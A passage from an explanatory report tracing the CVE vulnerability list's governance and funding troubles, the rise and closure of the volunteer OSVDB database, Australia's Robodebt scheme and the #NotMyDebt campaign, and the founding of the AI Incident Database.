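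MITRE struggled with the volume almost from the start. In summer 2000 ten organisations sent it copies of their databases, about 8,400 submissions in all. MITRE discarded 2,500 that were duplicates or not vulnerabilities, and 3,900 more lacked enough detail to use. It set 1,100 aside for study. The remaining 900 yielded 563 candidates, which reached the board in September 2001, more than a year later. Meanwhile a backlog of new vulnerabilities had built up.

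MITRE responded by letting other organisations assign numbers. It gave these CVE Numbering Authorities a pool of unused numbers, which they could assign without telling MITRE what the vulnerability was until it became public. This reduced both MITRE's workload and the risk of leaks. At first only major software vendors and neutral coordinators qualified, and each needed a member on the board. By 2025 there were hundreds of numbering authorities. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* explains that they now assign every record and that most of them are vendors.

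This gave vendors a say over the record of their own faults. Martin and colleagues set out a rule that researchers who found a hole in a numbering authority's product had to get the number from that company. Under that rule, Jeremy Allison would have had to ask Microsoft for a number in 1997. MITRE saw the risk and required vendors to number even holes too minor for their own advisories, but it relied on companies to apply that rule against themselves.

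### The April 2025 funding scare

In 2025 MITRE ran CVE under a Department of Homeland Security contract funded through CISA, a DHS agency facing deep cuts. The contract had paid MITRE about $40 million the year before. On 15 April MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE board that the contract would expire the next day. MITRE told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the existing list would stay online but nobody would add to it.

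Security staff feared that their tools would gradually miss more new vulnerabilities, because scanners and patching systems around the world took their data from the list. It is hard to say how close CVE came to stopping. Barsoum also wrote that the government was making "considerable efforts" to keep MITRE in its role, and people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been settled at the last minute before.

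That night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*. The technology news site The Stack understood that the extension would last only 11 months.

On 16 April several board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. Kent Landfield, one of its officers, who had represented NFR on the board in 1999, said CVE was "too important to be vulnerable itself". The board members had been planning the foundation for a year because they thought a list used worldwide should not depend on one government.

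Europeans began to build alternatives. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, developed its own identifiers. These systems reduce the risk that numbering stops, but they could bring back some of the confusion of 1998 if the lists diverge, because people would again have to work out which numbers refer to the same vulnerability.

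### The contract that replaced it

CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract before the extension ran out. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), published in March, cites sources who said CVE had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the programme had previously had to compete for leftover money. The Foundation began to rethink its plans.

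However, the board does not know what is in the contract. One member repeatedly asked for it at meetings, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request went unanswered. An anonymous source close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The board now has 24 members but mainly advises, while MITRE takes the final decisions, much as it did in 1999.

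That arrangement mattered less when CVE was a list of 321 vulnerabilities. Now a board member who wants to know how CISA will judge MITRE's performance, or when the money could next run out, has to trust what the two organisations say. Allor was pleased about the funding but said the measure of whether CVE serves the public "can't be secret". In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a planned addition to the 2027 US defence bill that would write CISA's role in CVE into law. This would be firmer than a contract but would tie the list more closely to one government.

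Some European countries were already uneasy about that tie. CSO Online reported discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE.

### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026

The money came just as the workload began to grow rapidly. By mid-November 2026, the numbering organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities since January, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 on 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025.

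In June, FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, expected about 66,000 CVEs for 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The count had passed 66,000 by mid-September, when the forecast stood at 96,000, and it passed 96,000 in November.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. No single programme accounts for much of it. Anthropic's Glasswing, a prominent AI effort to find flaws, had produced 442 of the year's records by 9 November, or about half a percent of them. The rest came from many researchers and companies using similar tools.

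Many of the holes had presumably been there for years, so a doubling of records does not mean software became twice as unsafe. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, part of the longer-term growth also comes from CVE letting more organisations issue numbers.

The number of holes that attackers exploit is a better guide to the danger, though trackers disagree on it. VulnCheck finds that the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4 percent, which would mean that exploited holes doubled along with the rest. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited holes in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 210, a rise of two thirds. Google's researchers evidently define exploitation more narrowly than VulnCheck, but on either measure administrators have more urgent holes to fix and far more records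 to search to find them.

In September CISA published a white paper on what it calls a "Quality Era" for CVE, which proposes changes to the programme's governance, participation, data systems and record contents (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). Experts whom Starks (2026) consulted for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* were sceptical. CISA had not released baseline figures, which outsiders need to judge whether the records improve. It had also not dealt with software identifiers, the standard codes for the affected products, so two companies can use the same name for a vulnerability but different names for the software that contains it.

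NIST's National Vulnerability Database also has problems. In April 2025 The Stack described it as arguably in a worse crisis than CVE. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for a time when AI finds the flaws, with comments due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Nick Leiserson, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that the whole system around CVE needed rebuilding, and proposed four structural changes. Later that month Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led vulnerability response at CISA, announced that she was leaving the agency after nearly six years.

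## OSVDB, the volunteer vulnerability database that closed in 2016

The Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) was a free project that aimed to supply details missing from CVE's list, including solutions, references and affected products. By November 2013 it held more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, over 20,000 more than CVE. Its leaders shut it down on 5 April 2016, and the work continued inside a company that sold the results.

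### From DEF CON to the public launch

The idea for OSVDB came from hackers who worried about what Symantec would do with Bugtraq's vulnerability database after buying SecurityFocus, according to HD Moore's account in Network World's *Open-source vulnerabilities database shuts down*. Moore, who later became known for the attack-testing toolkit Metasploit, announced OSVDB at DEF CON on 1 August 2002. The founders, who included Rain Forest Puppy, argued about what it should be and who should fund it, and most gave up within a few months.

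Jake Kouns and Chris Sullo took over about a year later and recruited Brian Martin that December. Martin, whose hacker name is Jericho, wrote the fullest account of the project, *OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned* (2020).

The site opened to the public on 31 March 2004. Its developer Forrest Rae posted the launch announcement, *Open Source Vulnerability Database Opens for Public Access* (2004), to Bugtraq. In it, Kouns said the main goal was to be "complete and without bias". The database had 1,800 verified entries, which companies and individuals could use under minimal conditions, according to Route Fifty's *New vulnerability database offers free security data* (2004). Dave Aitel, whose company sold an attack-testing tool, asked on the Dailydave mailing list whether he could put the data straight into his product. Sullo replied "Absolutely" and added that OSVDB still needed volunteers.

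### Fifteen minutes a week

The plan was for a thousand or more security professionals to give 15 minutes a week each, or at least 250 hours a week in total. In *Full Disclosure* (Lyman, 2001), Shawn Hernan of CERT/CC had suggested allowing roughly 20 minutes to evaluate each new vulnerability. At that rate, 250 hours would cover 750 entries a week, or 39,000 a year, far more than the 3,000 or so new vulnerabilities Hernan expected in 2001.

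Even when OSVDB was much busier, volunteers could in theory have handled the work. According to OSVDB's *Challenge* (2010), the project was adding 10,000 to 12,000 entries a year. At 20 minutes per entry, 12,000 entries would take 4,000 hours a year, or about 77 hours a week, which 308 people could cover by working 15 minutes a week each. By December 2007, OSVDB had credited more than 300 volunteers (OSVDB, 2007).

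In practice, Martin and one other person, known as Lyger, had done over 95 percent of the work up to then, when OSVDB had nearly 40,000 entries. If each entry had taken 20 minutes, the two would have worked about 12,700 hours, or some 1,700 hours a year each since the launch, which is a full-time job without pay. Martin wrote that they could keep up with CVE's output but could not complete the entries to their own standard. Many entries began as little more than a title and some links.

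In a March 2012 message to the CVE board, Martin wrote that the other volunteers had contributed less than 1 percent of the data in about eight years, and that fewer than five had stayed to become core contributors. He guessed that the bottom 1,000 people to sign up had together done less than the eighth most active contributor. The project had offered volunteers rewards, internships and charity work to put on a CV. He later put the volunteers' share as low as 0.001 percent, or about one entry. That can't be literally true, since Moore remembers being one of several heavy contributors in the early days, so the 2012 figure is more believable.

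The plan didn't account for the time needed to check every entry and for contributors to learn the format. Suppose a moderator spends an hour helping a new volunteer, then five minutes checking each entry that would have taken the moderator 20 minutes to write. Each entry saves the moderator 15 minutes, so the project gains time only after the fourth. A volunteer who also takes 20 minutes per entry and works 15 minutes a week would finish the fourth in the sixth week. Martin says that new recruits were rare and tended to disappear after a week.

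Martin and Steven Christey of CVE once swapped roles for a single vulnerability, each writing it up for the other's database. He concluded that it would not be easy to train even a dozen outsiders to CVE's standards.

### Attempts to pay for it

In April 2004 OSVDB's leaders set up a nonprofit, the Open Security Foundation. When it gained tax-exempt status the following year, Kouns said in Help Net Security's *OSVDB Recognized as 501(c)3 Non-Profit Organization* that the project could now seek funding and keep the information free "for years to come". But few people donated to the foundation, and its officers often paid for hosting and development themselves. The foundation reported revenue of $6,000 for 2014.

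OSVDB's sponsors often gave services instead of money. Google supported the project through its Summer of Code programme in 2006 and 2007, Layered Technologies hosted the site, and GFI gave money. Martin wrote that the project needed sponsors to improve the database, but companies did not want to sponsor one that needed improvement. More than one sponsor left because visitors already knew the security companies that advertised and didn't click on their ads.

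In January 2010 the project tried to raise $9,000 by 1 April. One of the three volunteers who usually published new entries offered to donate 50 cents for each vulnerability added in that time, about $1,500 at the normal rate of new entries, and hoped five others would match it. A month later Kouns (2010), in *State of the Union 2010*, called the reliance on volunteers "an unsustainable model".

By then the leaders had also tried charging for the database. When they launched a new version of the site in December 2007, they changed "Open Source" in the name to "Open Sourced", to signal that the information came from open sources but no longer carried an open-source licence. Individuals could still use it free, but companies that built it into their products had to pay. According to Martin, hardly any did. The few that showed interest worried about the quality of the data and about having no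 one to call for support.

A partnership between the foundation and Risk Based Security, which began in February 2011, finally brought in enough money. Moore says that Kouns had started the company and that it held an exclusive licence to OSVDB's content. It hired staff to enter the data, sold the full version and passed much of it back to the free site. Martin later wrote that CVE and a related project cost over $1.5 million a year, more than three times what Risk Based Security spent. That suggests a professional vulnerability database cost about half a million dollars a year, more than 50 times the 2010 fundraising target.

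The partnership also made the free site a competitor of the company that funded it. Martin recalls prospective customers asking "why pay for a vulnerability feed when we can scrape it from OSVDB?" Scraping is using a program to copy a website's pages in bulk.

### Companies that copied the data

Martin says that dozens of security companies built on OSVDB's data and that some made seven-figure sums. When the project found a company using the data commercially without permission, it asked the company to contribute, pay a licence fee or stop copying. One company that was clearly making a lot of money from the data offered $20.

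In May 2014 Martin publicly accused two companies, McAfee and Spain's S21sec, of copying OSVDB's data. He told Pauli (2014), in *McAfee accused of McSlurping Open Source Vulnerability Database*, that S21sec started some months after it was told by email that its intended use required a licence. McAfee, he said, started some months after it had negotiated to buy the data and then backed out. OSVDB counted 2,219 requests from McAfee in under three days, and said the scripts kept changing how they identified themselves to get past its defences. McAfee said it was investigating.

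Security researcher Robert Graham defended McAfee in Errata Security's *No, McAfee didn't violate ethics scraping OSVDB* (2014). He argued that anyone may read what a website makes public, by hand or by program, and that only republishing it could be wrong. Security people had defended this principle when prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz with scraping, and Graham thought they should still defend it when the scraper was a large company. He also guessed that an engineer was just trying out the data. Two law professors disagreed with him about the law. Michael Fraser said that copyright covers original expression but not facts, and that downloading such expression without permission would be a breach. Andrew Christie thought the manual work behind the entries probably earned them protection, though he called his view preliminary.

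Graham's point about public pages is fair, but it does not address Martin's complaint that both companies already knew the price and took the data anyway. Winning the argument would not have helped OSVDB much, because a site that anyone can read is easy to copy, and measures that stop copying also hinder readers. Moore recalls that the leaders first put bulk downloads behind a login, then ended them, and then added captchas, puzzles that distinguish people from programs.

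### Two explanations for the closure

*OSVDB Shut Down Permanently*, by Kovacs, quotes the closing notice, in which Martin wrote that he and others had tried for more than ten years to keep the project going, at a high cost to themselves. He said the industry "simply did not want to contribute". Vendors unhappy with their entries had also sent legal threats.

Moore blamed the leaders, who in his view had moved from "open source", where anyone could use the data, to "open sourced", where they owned it. He says Kouns complained about the community and threatened about once a year to close the project, and that by about 2005 it was clear OSVDB would not stay open. Others said on Twitter that OSVDB had become a business, and that CVE was more open because people could download all of it.

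The dates support Martin's claim about the shortage of help. Two people were doing almost everything before December 2007, when companies could still use the data for free, so the later restrictions can't have caused the shortage. However, his complaint about companies profiting from the data applies only after that date, since in 2004 Sullo had told a commercial toolmaker to go ahead and use it.

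Moore's date looks too early. In February 2007, Wiesmann (2007), in *Looking for OS Licence for DB Dump*, still found OSVDB's terms under the name "Free License". That December, Kouns (2007), in *Sun JDK Confusion Revisited*, told users that they would need an account to download the database. Talk of closing did start early. Shostack + Friends Blog's *OSVDB Needs Programmers* describes a notice headed "OSVDB is Closing" that was really an appeal for developers. The notice asked for people who knew PHP, so it probably predates the December 2007 rewrite in another language.

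Martin wrote that the project only wanted to charge those who sought to profit from its work. The final terms, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) License*, went further. Funded academic research needed a licensing agreement to use the data. Nonprofits and educational organisations needed explicit permission to use it in their products, services or statistics. Volunteers' contributions became the project's property. After 2011, anyone who gave OSVDB 15 minutes a week was contributing to a database that a company sold under an exclusive licence. This was a good reason not to volunteer, but it came too late to explain the early shortage of volunteers.

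Martin's explanation is weakest for the last two years. In late May 2015 Risk Based Security moved to a new data-entry system and stopped updating the free site. Nobody complained for months, which Martin took as a sign of indifference. But the free site was already falling behind, and regular users may have stopped relying on it. It had passed 100,000 vulnerabilities in November 2013, and Softpedia (2016) gives the final total as just over 106,000. If both figures are right, it had grown by about 4,000 a year before the updates stopped, less than half the number OSVDB had counted for 2012 alone. By February 2016 the whole site redirected to the project's blog, and in March someone on a Debian mailing list (2016) asked what had happened to it.

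Volunteers could not sustain OSVDB because the industry did not help. By the time the free site closed, however, Risk Based Security was paying for the work and had taken on the project's data, methods and leaders. Those leaders closed the site because free data undercut the product that paid the staff.

### Where the data went

Several people offered to take over the database or host a copy. Martin refused, arguing that they were demanding the whole database after contributing almost nothing to it. Moore said nobody could legally run a mirror. Dozens of security products, including Metasploit, referred to OSVDB entries that were no longer available, and many vulnerabilities had no other identifier.

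OSVDB's data remained available in VulnDB, a commercial database sold by Risk Based Security. The company's sales sheet *Why VulnDB* (2022) listed 277,673 entries for VulnDB and 167,626 for CVE. The security company Flashpoint now owns VulnDB, and Martin is Flashpoint's "Vulnerability Historian", according to its *VulnDB Uncovers 100,000+ Hidden Vulnerabilities Beyond CVE*. Another company, VulnCheck, also sells vulnerability data.

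Free access to Secunia, a rival database, also shrank. In August 2014, Ken warned in *FYI, change to Secunia vuln db EULA* that Secunia now barred companies, nonprofits and public authorities from using its data, leaving it open only to students, the press, private persons and hobbyists. A database that combines free and paid access can last, though. VulDB, which is separate from OSVDB, began as a private project in 1997 and has had a company behind it since 2002. According to VulDB's *Free Features*, anyone can read the site, and the company sells commercial access. It sometimes requires registration to identify people who break the rules.

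When OSVDB closed, the public lost a second count of vulnerabilities to compare with CVE's. When a participant in the 2012 discussion on the CVE board worried that CVE's falling totals were misleading executives, Martin recalled that OSVDB and other databases had shown roughly the same drop. In 2013 the testing company NSS Labs reported that disclosures had fallen for five years until 2012, and that over 90 percent were moderate or high in severity. Jericho (2013) replied with OSVDB's figures, in which disclosures rose from 7,879 in 2009 to 8,835 in 2010. Only about 70 percent of all OSVDB entries had scores in the moderate or high range, although some had no score.

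OSVDB's editors also found vulnerabilities that other databases had missed. In *Vulnerability Counts and OSVDB Advocacy* (2008), Martin described how they read vendors' lists of changes, where companies sometimes mentioned security fixes they had not announced. They listed 27 vulnerabilities in the discussion software Beehive Forum, while no other database he checked had more than 8. They had time for this partly because they could copy routine entries that other databases published free, a practice Martin called "VDB inbreeding".

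Anyone who wants to know how much CVE misses today has to rely heavily on companies that profit from the gap. Flashpoint says VulnDB has over 100,000 vulnerabilities that are not in CVE. Yet Flashpoint (2026) counted 44,509 disclosures in 2025, fewer than the 48,150 records added to CVE that year. Part of the difference may come from CVE numbering older vulnerabilities and from entries that VulnDB rejects. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (Jericho, 2026) mentions 311 disclosures in 2025 that VulnDB judged not to be vulnerabilities, less than a tenth of the difference. Outsiders cannot check VulnDB's entries to explain the rest, as they could with the entries on OSVDB's website.

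Paying customers also hear about some vulnerabilities first. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* says the company delivered 6,808 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, or 31 percent of all disclosures, well before the free National Vulnerability Database had processed or published them.

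## NotMyDebt and Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for welfare overpayments that it had no lawful basis for claiming. The scheme, officially called the Online Compliance Intervention, became known as Robodebt. At the end of 2016 volunteers started a website, #NotMyDebt, to collect accounts from people who had received the government's letters. The site's contributors were the people the scheme had harmed, whereas OSVDB's contributors had needed some knowledge of security to write an entry.

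### How the scheme invented income

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, has to calculate payments from what a person earned each fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office less precisely, sometimes as one sum for the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, used a program to compare the two sets of figures. When they differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.

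Catherine Holmes, the former judge who later led a royal commission on the scheme, described the next step in her overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. When that period was the whole year, as it often was, each fortnight got one 26th of the total.

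Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She reports everything correctly. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The system divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while she was on benefits. It recalculates her benefits as if she had earned that income and bills her for the difference, possibly with a 10 percent penalty. If the employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the system would have divided by 13 and found nothing wrong.

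The system used a simple rule, not machine learning. DHS told senators that its automated debt calculation tool dated from 2003, but it had removed most of the human checking. Officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016, DHS sent out 20,000 notices a week. It had planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate.

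Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. In pilots that year, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so DHS could have foreseen that it would average the income of most of the others. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

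### A website built over New Year

The #NotMyDebt hashtag took off on Twitter on 26 December 2016, according to researchers in The Conversation. Lyndsey Jackson, a web developer on maternity leave in the small South Australian town of Moonta, built the NotMyDebt website over the New Year weekend. She contacted Asher Wolf, a freelance journalist and activist who led the hashtag campaign. Power to Persuade's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along* also credits Amy Patterson and anonymous volunteers.

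Volunteers did all the work on NotMyDebt. SBS's *Meet the regional mums taking on the government's automated debt recovery scheme* describes many of them as women from regional Australia who had left paid work to care for others. Jackson taught dozens of them web skills. She had thought an organisation might eventually take over the site, but volunteers were still running it in 2019.

In RealKM's *Giving language to the people*, Jackson explained how the volunteers gathered the stories. When somebody mentioned a debt on Facebook or Twitter, a volunteer asked that person to submit an account to the website. Jackson had hoped for 20 stories, but more than 300 arrived in the first month or so, and the total was 1,231 by late 2019. The volunteers published stories on the site and shared them on social media, next to advice on how to appeal.

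Jackson spoke about collecting and sharing stories but not about checking them against payslips or Centrelink letters. A reader therefore could not tell from one story whether that person's debt was wrong. This mattered less because the site also explained how dividing a year's earnings by 26 produced false debts. Anyone could test that explanation with a calculator, which is seldom possible with testimony from chatbot users. The explanation showed that the method was unsound, but not how many of the 1,231 contributors owed nothing.

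The activists also helped name the problem. The researchers in The Conversation say the activists introduced the word "robodebt" in late 2016, while SBS credits the media. Jackson remembered that the first television reports lacked the language to explain what was going wrong. Officials objected to the nickname, but by 2022 it was in the title of the royal commission.

### "Scoring political points"

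Others besides the volunteers also complained. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, explaining that averaging produced wrong debts. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, says he raised the alarm with ministers and the Ombudsman that year. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist about the errors. According to the commission's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Tudge heard of the allegations on 10 January and, in less than 15 minutes, dictated comments for the journalist that did not address the wrong debts.

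DHS paused the scheme that month to fix practical problems, then resumed it. Meanwhile, the government fought its critics in the press. Rachelle Miller, a ministerial media adviser, later testified that she had placed stories about welfare cheats with "more friendly media", according to tdunlop's *The #RoboDebt Royal Commissioner thanks social media*. The department also released private information about a complainant, which must have discouraged others from going public.

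In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was lawful, and ministers cited his report as proof for years. DSS officials had misled his office about the 2014 legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one of them, Serena Wilson, had done so intentionally and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell of DHS for misleading DSS officers in 2015. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

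#NotMyDebt drew on its stories for a submission to a Senate inquiry. The committee's majority reported in June 2017 that the scheme lacked procedural fairness at every stage. The Register's *Oz senate committee says 'robo-debt' program was 'set up to fail'* (2017) covered the finding and the government senators' dismissal of it. Their dissent, which the Parliament of Australia published with the report, accused #NotMyDebt and similar groups of "aiming solely at scoring political points" instead of offering practical help.

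The second half of that charge was wrong, because the website told people how to appeal. The first half was weak in 2017. According to researchers writing in The Conversation, a large wave of accounts supporting the opposition Labor Party began joining the campaign in early 2019, though some Labor politicians had become active earlier.

The department's figures gave the dissenting senators a better argument. Of 130,000 debts raised between July 2016 and January 2017, DHS had later reduced only 3.5 percent, or about 4,550, to zero. But that figure counted only people whose debts DHS had corrected. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, a chapter of the same Senate report, describes people who paid debts they did not believe they owed because challenging them was too stressful. Others started paying because they thought the government wouldn't make a mistake. The official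 count therefore had its own reporting bias, which made the scheme look more accurate than it was.

By June 2017 officials knew of the volunteers' record. DHS had already made its letters clearer, added a phone number and stopped automatically charging the penalty to people who engaged with it. The government formally responded to the inquiry that September, but DHS kept averaging people's income. It had acted on complaints that the system was hard to use but ignored the main complaint, that the debts were unsound.

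### How the scheme ended

Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases but kept using averaging in others, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In 2018 one member relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. DSS then consulted the law firm Clayton Utz, which advised in a draft that August that the averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

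Two people with debts, Masterton and Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt to zero in the hope of ending her case, but it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis alone, and other recipients began a class action the same day. The government then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

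In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled the debts that others had not paid. That November it settled the class action for $112 million, on the day the trial was due to begin. A second Senate inquiry had begun in 2019. *Robodebt* (2022), a legal blog's extract from the committee's report, shows that the committee endorsed the description "massive failure of public administration".

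A new Labor government set up the royal commission in August 2022. Holmes reported on 7 July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two of the report's 57 recommendations concerned automated decisions in general (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions, with a clear way to seek review and published rules and algorithms. The second was that it consider giving a body the power to audit them.

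The commission's evidence also reopened the question of compensation, because the first settlement had not considered that evidence. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gave the payment deadline as the end of 2026, and parliament passed a law in September to protect the money from tax and income tests. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that funded the class action has appealed over its own payout.

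### What the volunteers changed

Holmes thought the government would not have changed its position without the two court cases. The Solicitor-General's advice rested on social security law, and he could have given it without reading any of the stories on the website. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the litigation. National Legal Aid's *Robodebt report highlights the connection between the public good and legal assistance* (2023) credits it with $1.76 billion in waived and refunded debts for more than 443,000 people. The volunteers did not discover the fault either. Journalists had begun reporting wrong debts, and the Council of Social Service had explained the cause, before or around the time Jackson built her site.

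The volunteers probably had influence by helping individuals and by keeping the issue in public discussion between 2017 and 2019, when ministers could answer any critic by citing the Ombudsman's report. Jackson told SBS that the project had helped thousands of people and stopped some from paying money they didn't owe. Nobody seems to have counted these cases, but the volunteers could help people without persuading a minister.

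The evidence for the activists' political influence comes from Twitter. Researchers writing in The Conversation found that about 100 accounts wrote around half of the early posts and drew responses from some 10,000 others. Calls for a royal commission also appeared in this phase. The researchers conclude that much of what Australians know about the scheme came from sustained pressure by these activists. Their data are good evidence of who kept talking about Robodebt, but they don't show whether Labor would have promised a royal commission anyway. By 2019 Labor had obvious reasons to attack the government over a scheme that was losing in court.

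The researchers also wrote that Holmes had highlighted the role citizen journalists had played since the scandal emerged, but "citizen journalists" was their phrase and her remarks were narrower. At the close of the hearings, Holmes praised Twitter's coverage of them as a "remarkably useful and important public service". She said it had given people access to the evidence while the traditional media's interest was "patchy", and added that some of the people tweeting had long been involved with the issue. She also acknowledged in her overview that traditional and social media were full of "demonstrably wrong debts" by January 2017. That vindicates what #NotMyDebt had published, but it does not credit the website with exposing the scheme.

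Her recommendations are consistent with this. She asked the government to consider the public interest work of legal aid services when it next reviewed their funding, and to consult the main advocacy bodies before changing the welfare system. Neither recommendation would give money or a formal role to a small group of volunteers running a website.

### Missing voices and the cost of delay

The 1,231 stories work out to about one for every 360 people National Legal Aid counts. The number of stories seems to have roughly kept pace with the number of debts. DHS had raised about a quarter of its 500,000 or more debts by January 2017, and about a quarter of the stories arrived in the site's first month or so. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the campaign did not attract a larger share of those affected as it became better known.

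The people NotMyDebt missed were probably worse off than those it reached. DHS wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked, and averaged their income when they did not answer. Holmes noted that many recipients lacked the means or ability to deal with an online system. They were therefore more likely to get a debt by averaging and less likely to post about it on Twitter or fill in a web form. Jackson told the Goulburn Post that she was motivated partly because people in regional areas had no idea what the scheme was doing to them. People who trusted the government's figures had no reason to look for the site. Some people with Robodebts died by suicide, and only relatives or friends could tell their stories.

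Welfare offices and legal centres could advise some of these people in person. The Senate committee heard that many went to an agency for help with paying, and only then learned that they should check whether they owed anything. A record compiled from those agencies' case files would have had its own gaps, but it would have included people who never used social media.

Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. At least 370,000 more debts followed, based on DHS's figure of 130,000 up to that January and the total of more than 500,000 that SBS reported in 2019. The original package was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, but by 2019 the scheme had recovered about $500 million and cost $400 million to run. The government later had to refund more than it had recovered by 2019. SBS News puts the total cost to the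 government at over $2.4 billion.

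## The AI Incident Database

NotMyDebt's volunteers collected accounts of one government scheme. In late 2018 Sean McGregor, a machine-learning engineer, began a list of failures by any kind of AI system in any country. It became the AI Incident Database (AIID), a free website whose editors gather news articles and official documents about harms linked to AI and give each event a number. Its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached incident 1697 by September 2026.

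### From private lists to a nonprofit

McGregor later recalled, in an essay for the AI Incident Database, that aviation and nuclear power recorded their failures systematically, while AI companies repeated one another's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record. The project received private lists of AI failures from Catherine Olsson (formerly of Google Brain), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Charlie Pownall, staff of CSET (a think tank at Georgetown University) and many anonymous contributors. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and research groups, launched the database publicly in November 2020 with McGregor's announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*.

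McGregor adopted aviation's practice of learning from incidents as well as accidents, and CVE's use of shared identifiers. In aviation, an accident involves deaths or substantial damage, while an incident is an event that greatly raises the risk of one, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. McGregor credited decades of lessons from both with a steep fall in aviation fatalities since 1970. His founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), describes the aim as a "collective memory" of failures.

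Neither air accident investigation nor CVE, the catalogue of software vulnerabilities, is a very good model for recording AI harms. Specialist teams investigate air accidents and publish their findings, whereas the AIID relies mostly on news reports. A CVE board member who doubted an entry could try to reproduce the vulnerability, but nobody can check a report of a wrongful arrest by repeating the arrest.

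McGregor expected product managers, risk officers and engineers to search the database before releasing a product. A company about to launch automatic translation, for instance, could look up incident 72, in which a social network translated "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested the user who had posted it. The company might then label machine translations clearly.

In March 2022, after a fivefold rise in funding, the database's backers formed a nonprofit to run it, the Responsible AI Collaborative, which advertised for its first paid staff (Responsible AI Collaborative, 2022). By July it had a full team, spread across California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam (Schwartz, 2022, *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*). In February 2024 UL Research Institutes, a safety-research organisation, took over development of the database's code, as it announced in *DSRI Partners With Responsible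 AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*.

### How a news story becomes an incident

In August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on a patient named Rebecca Green. Her urologist had used an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and writes the notes, and the notes contained a false claim that she took illegal drugs. The AIID added the article on 18 September as report 7975 and listed the event as incident 1695.

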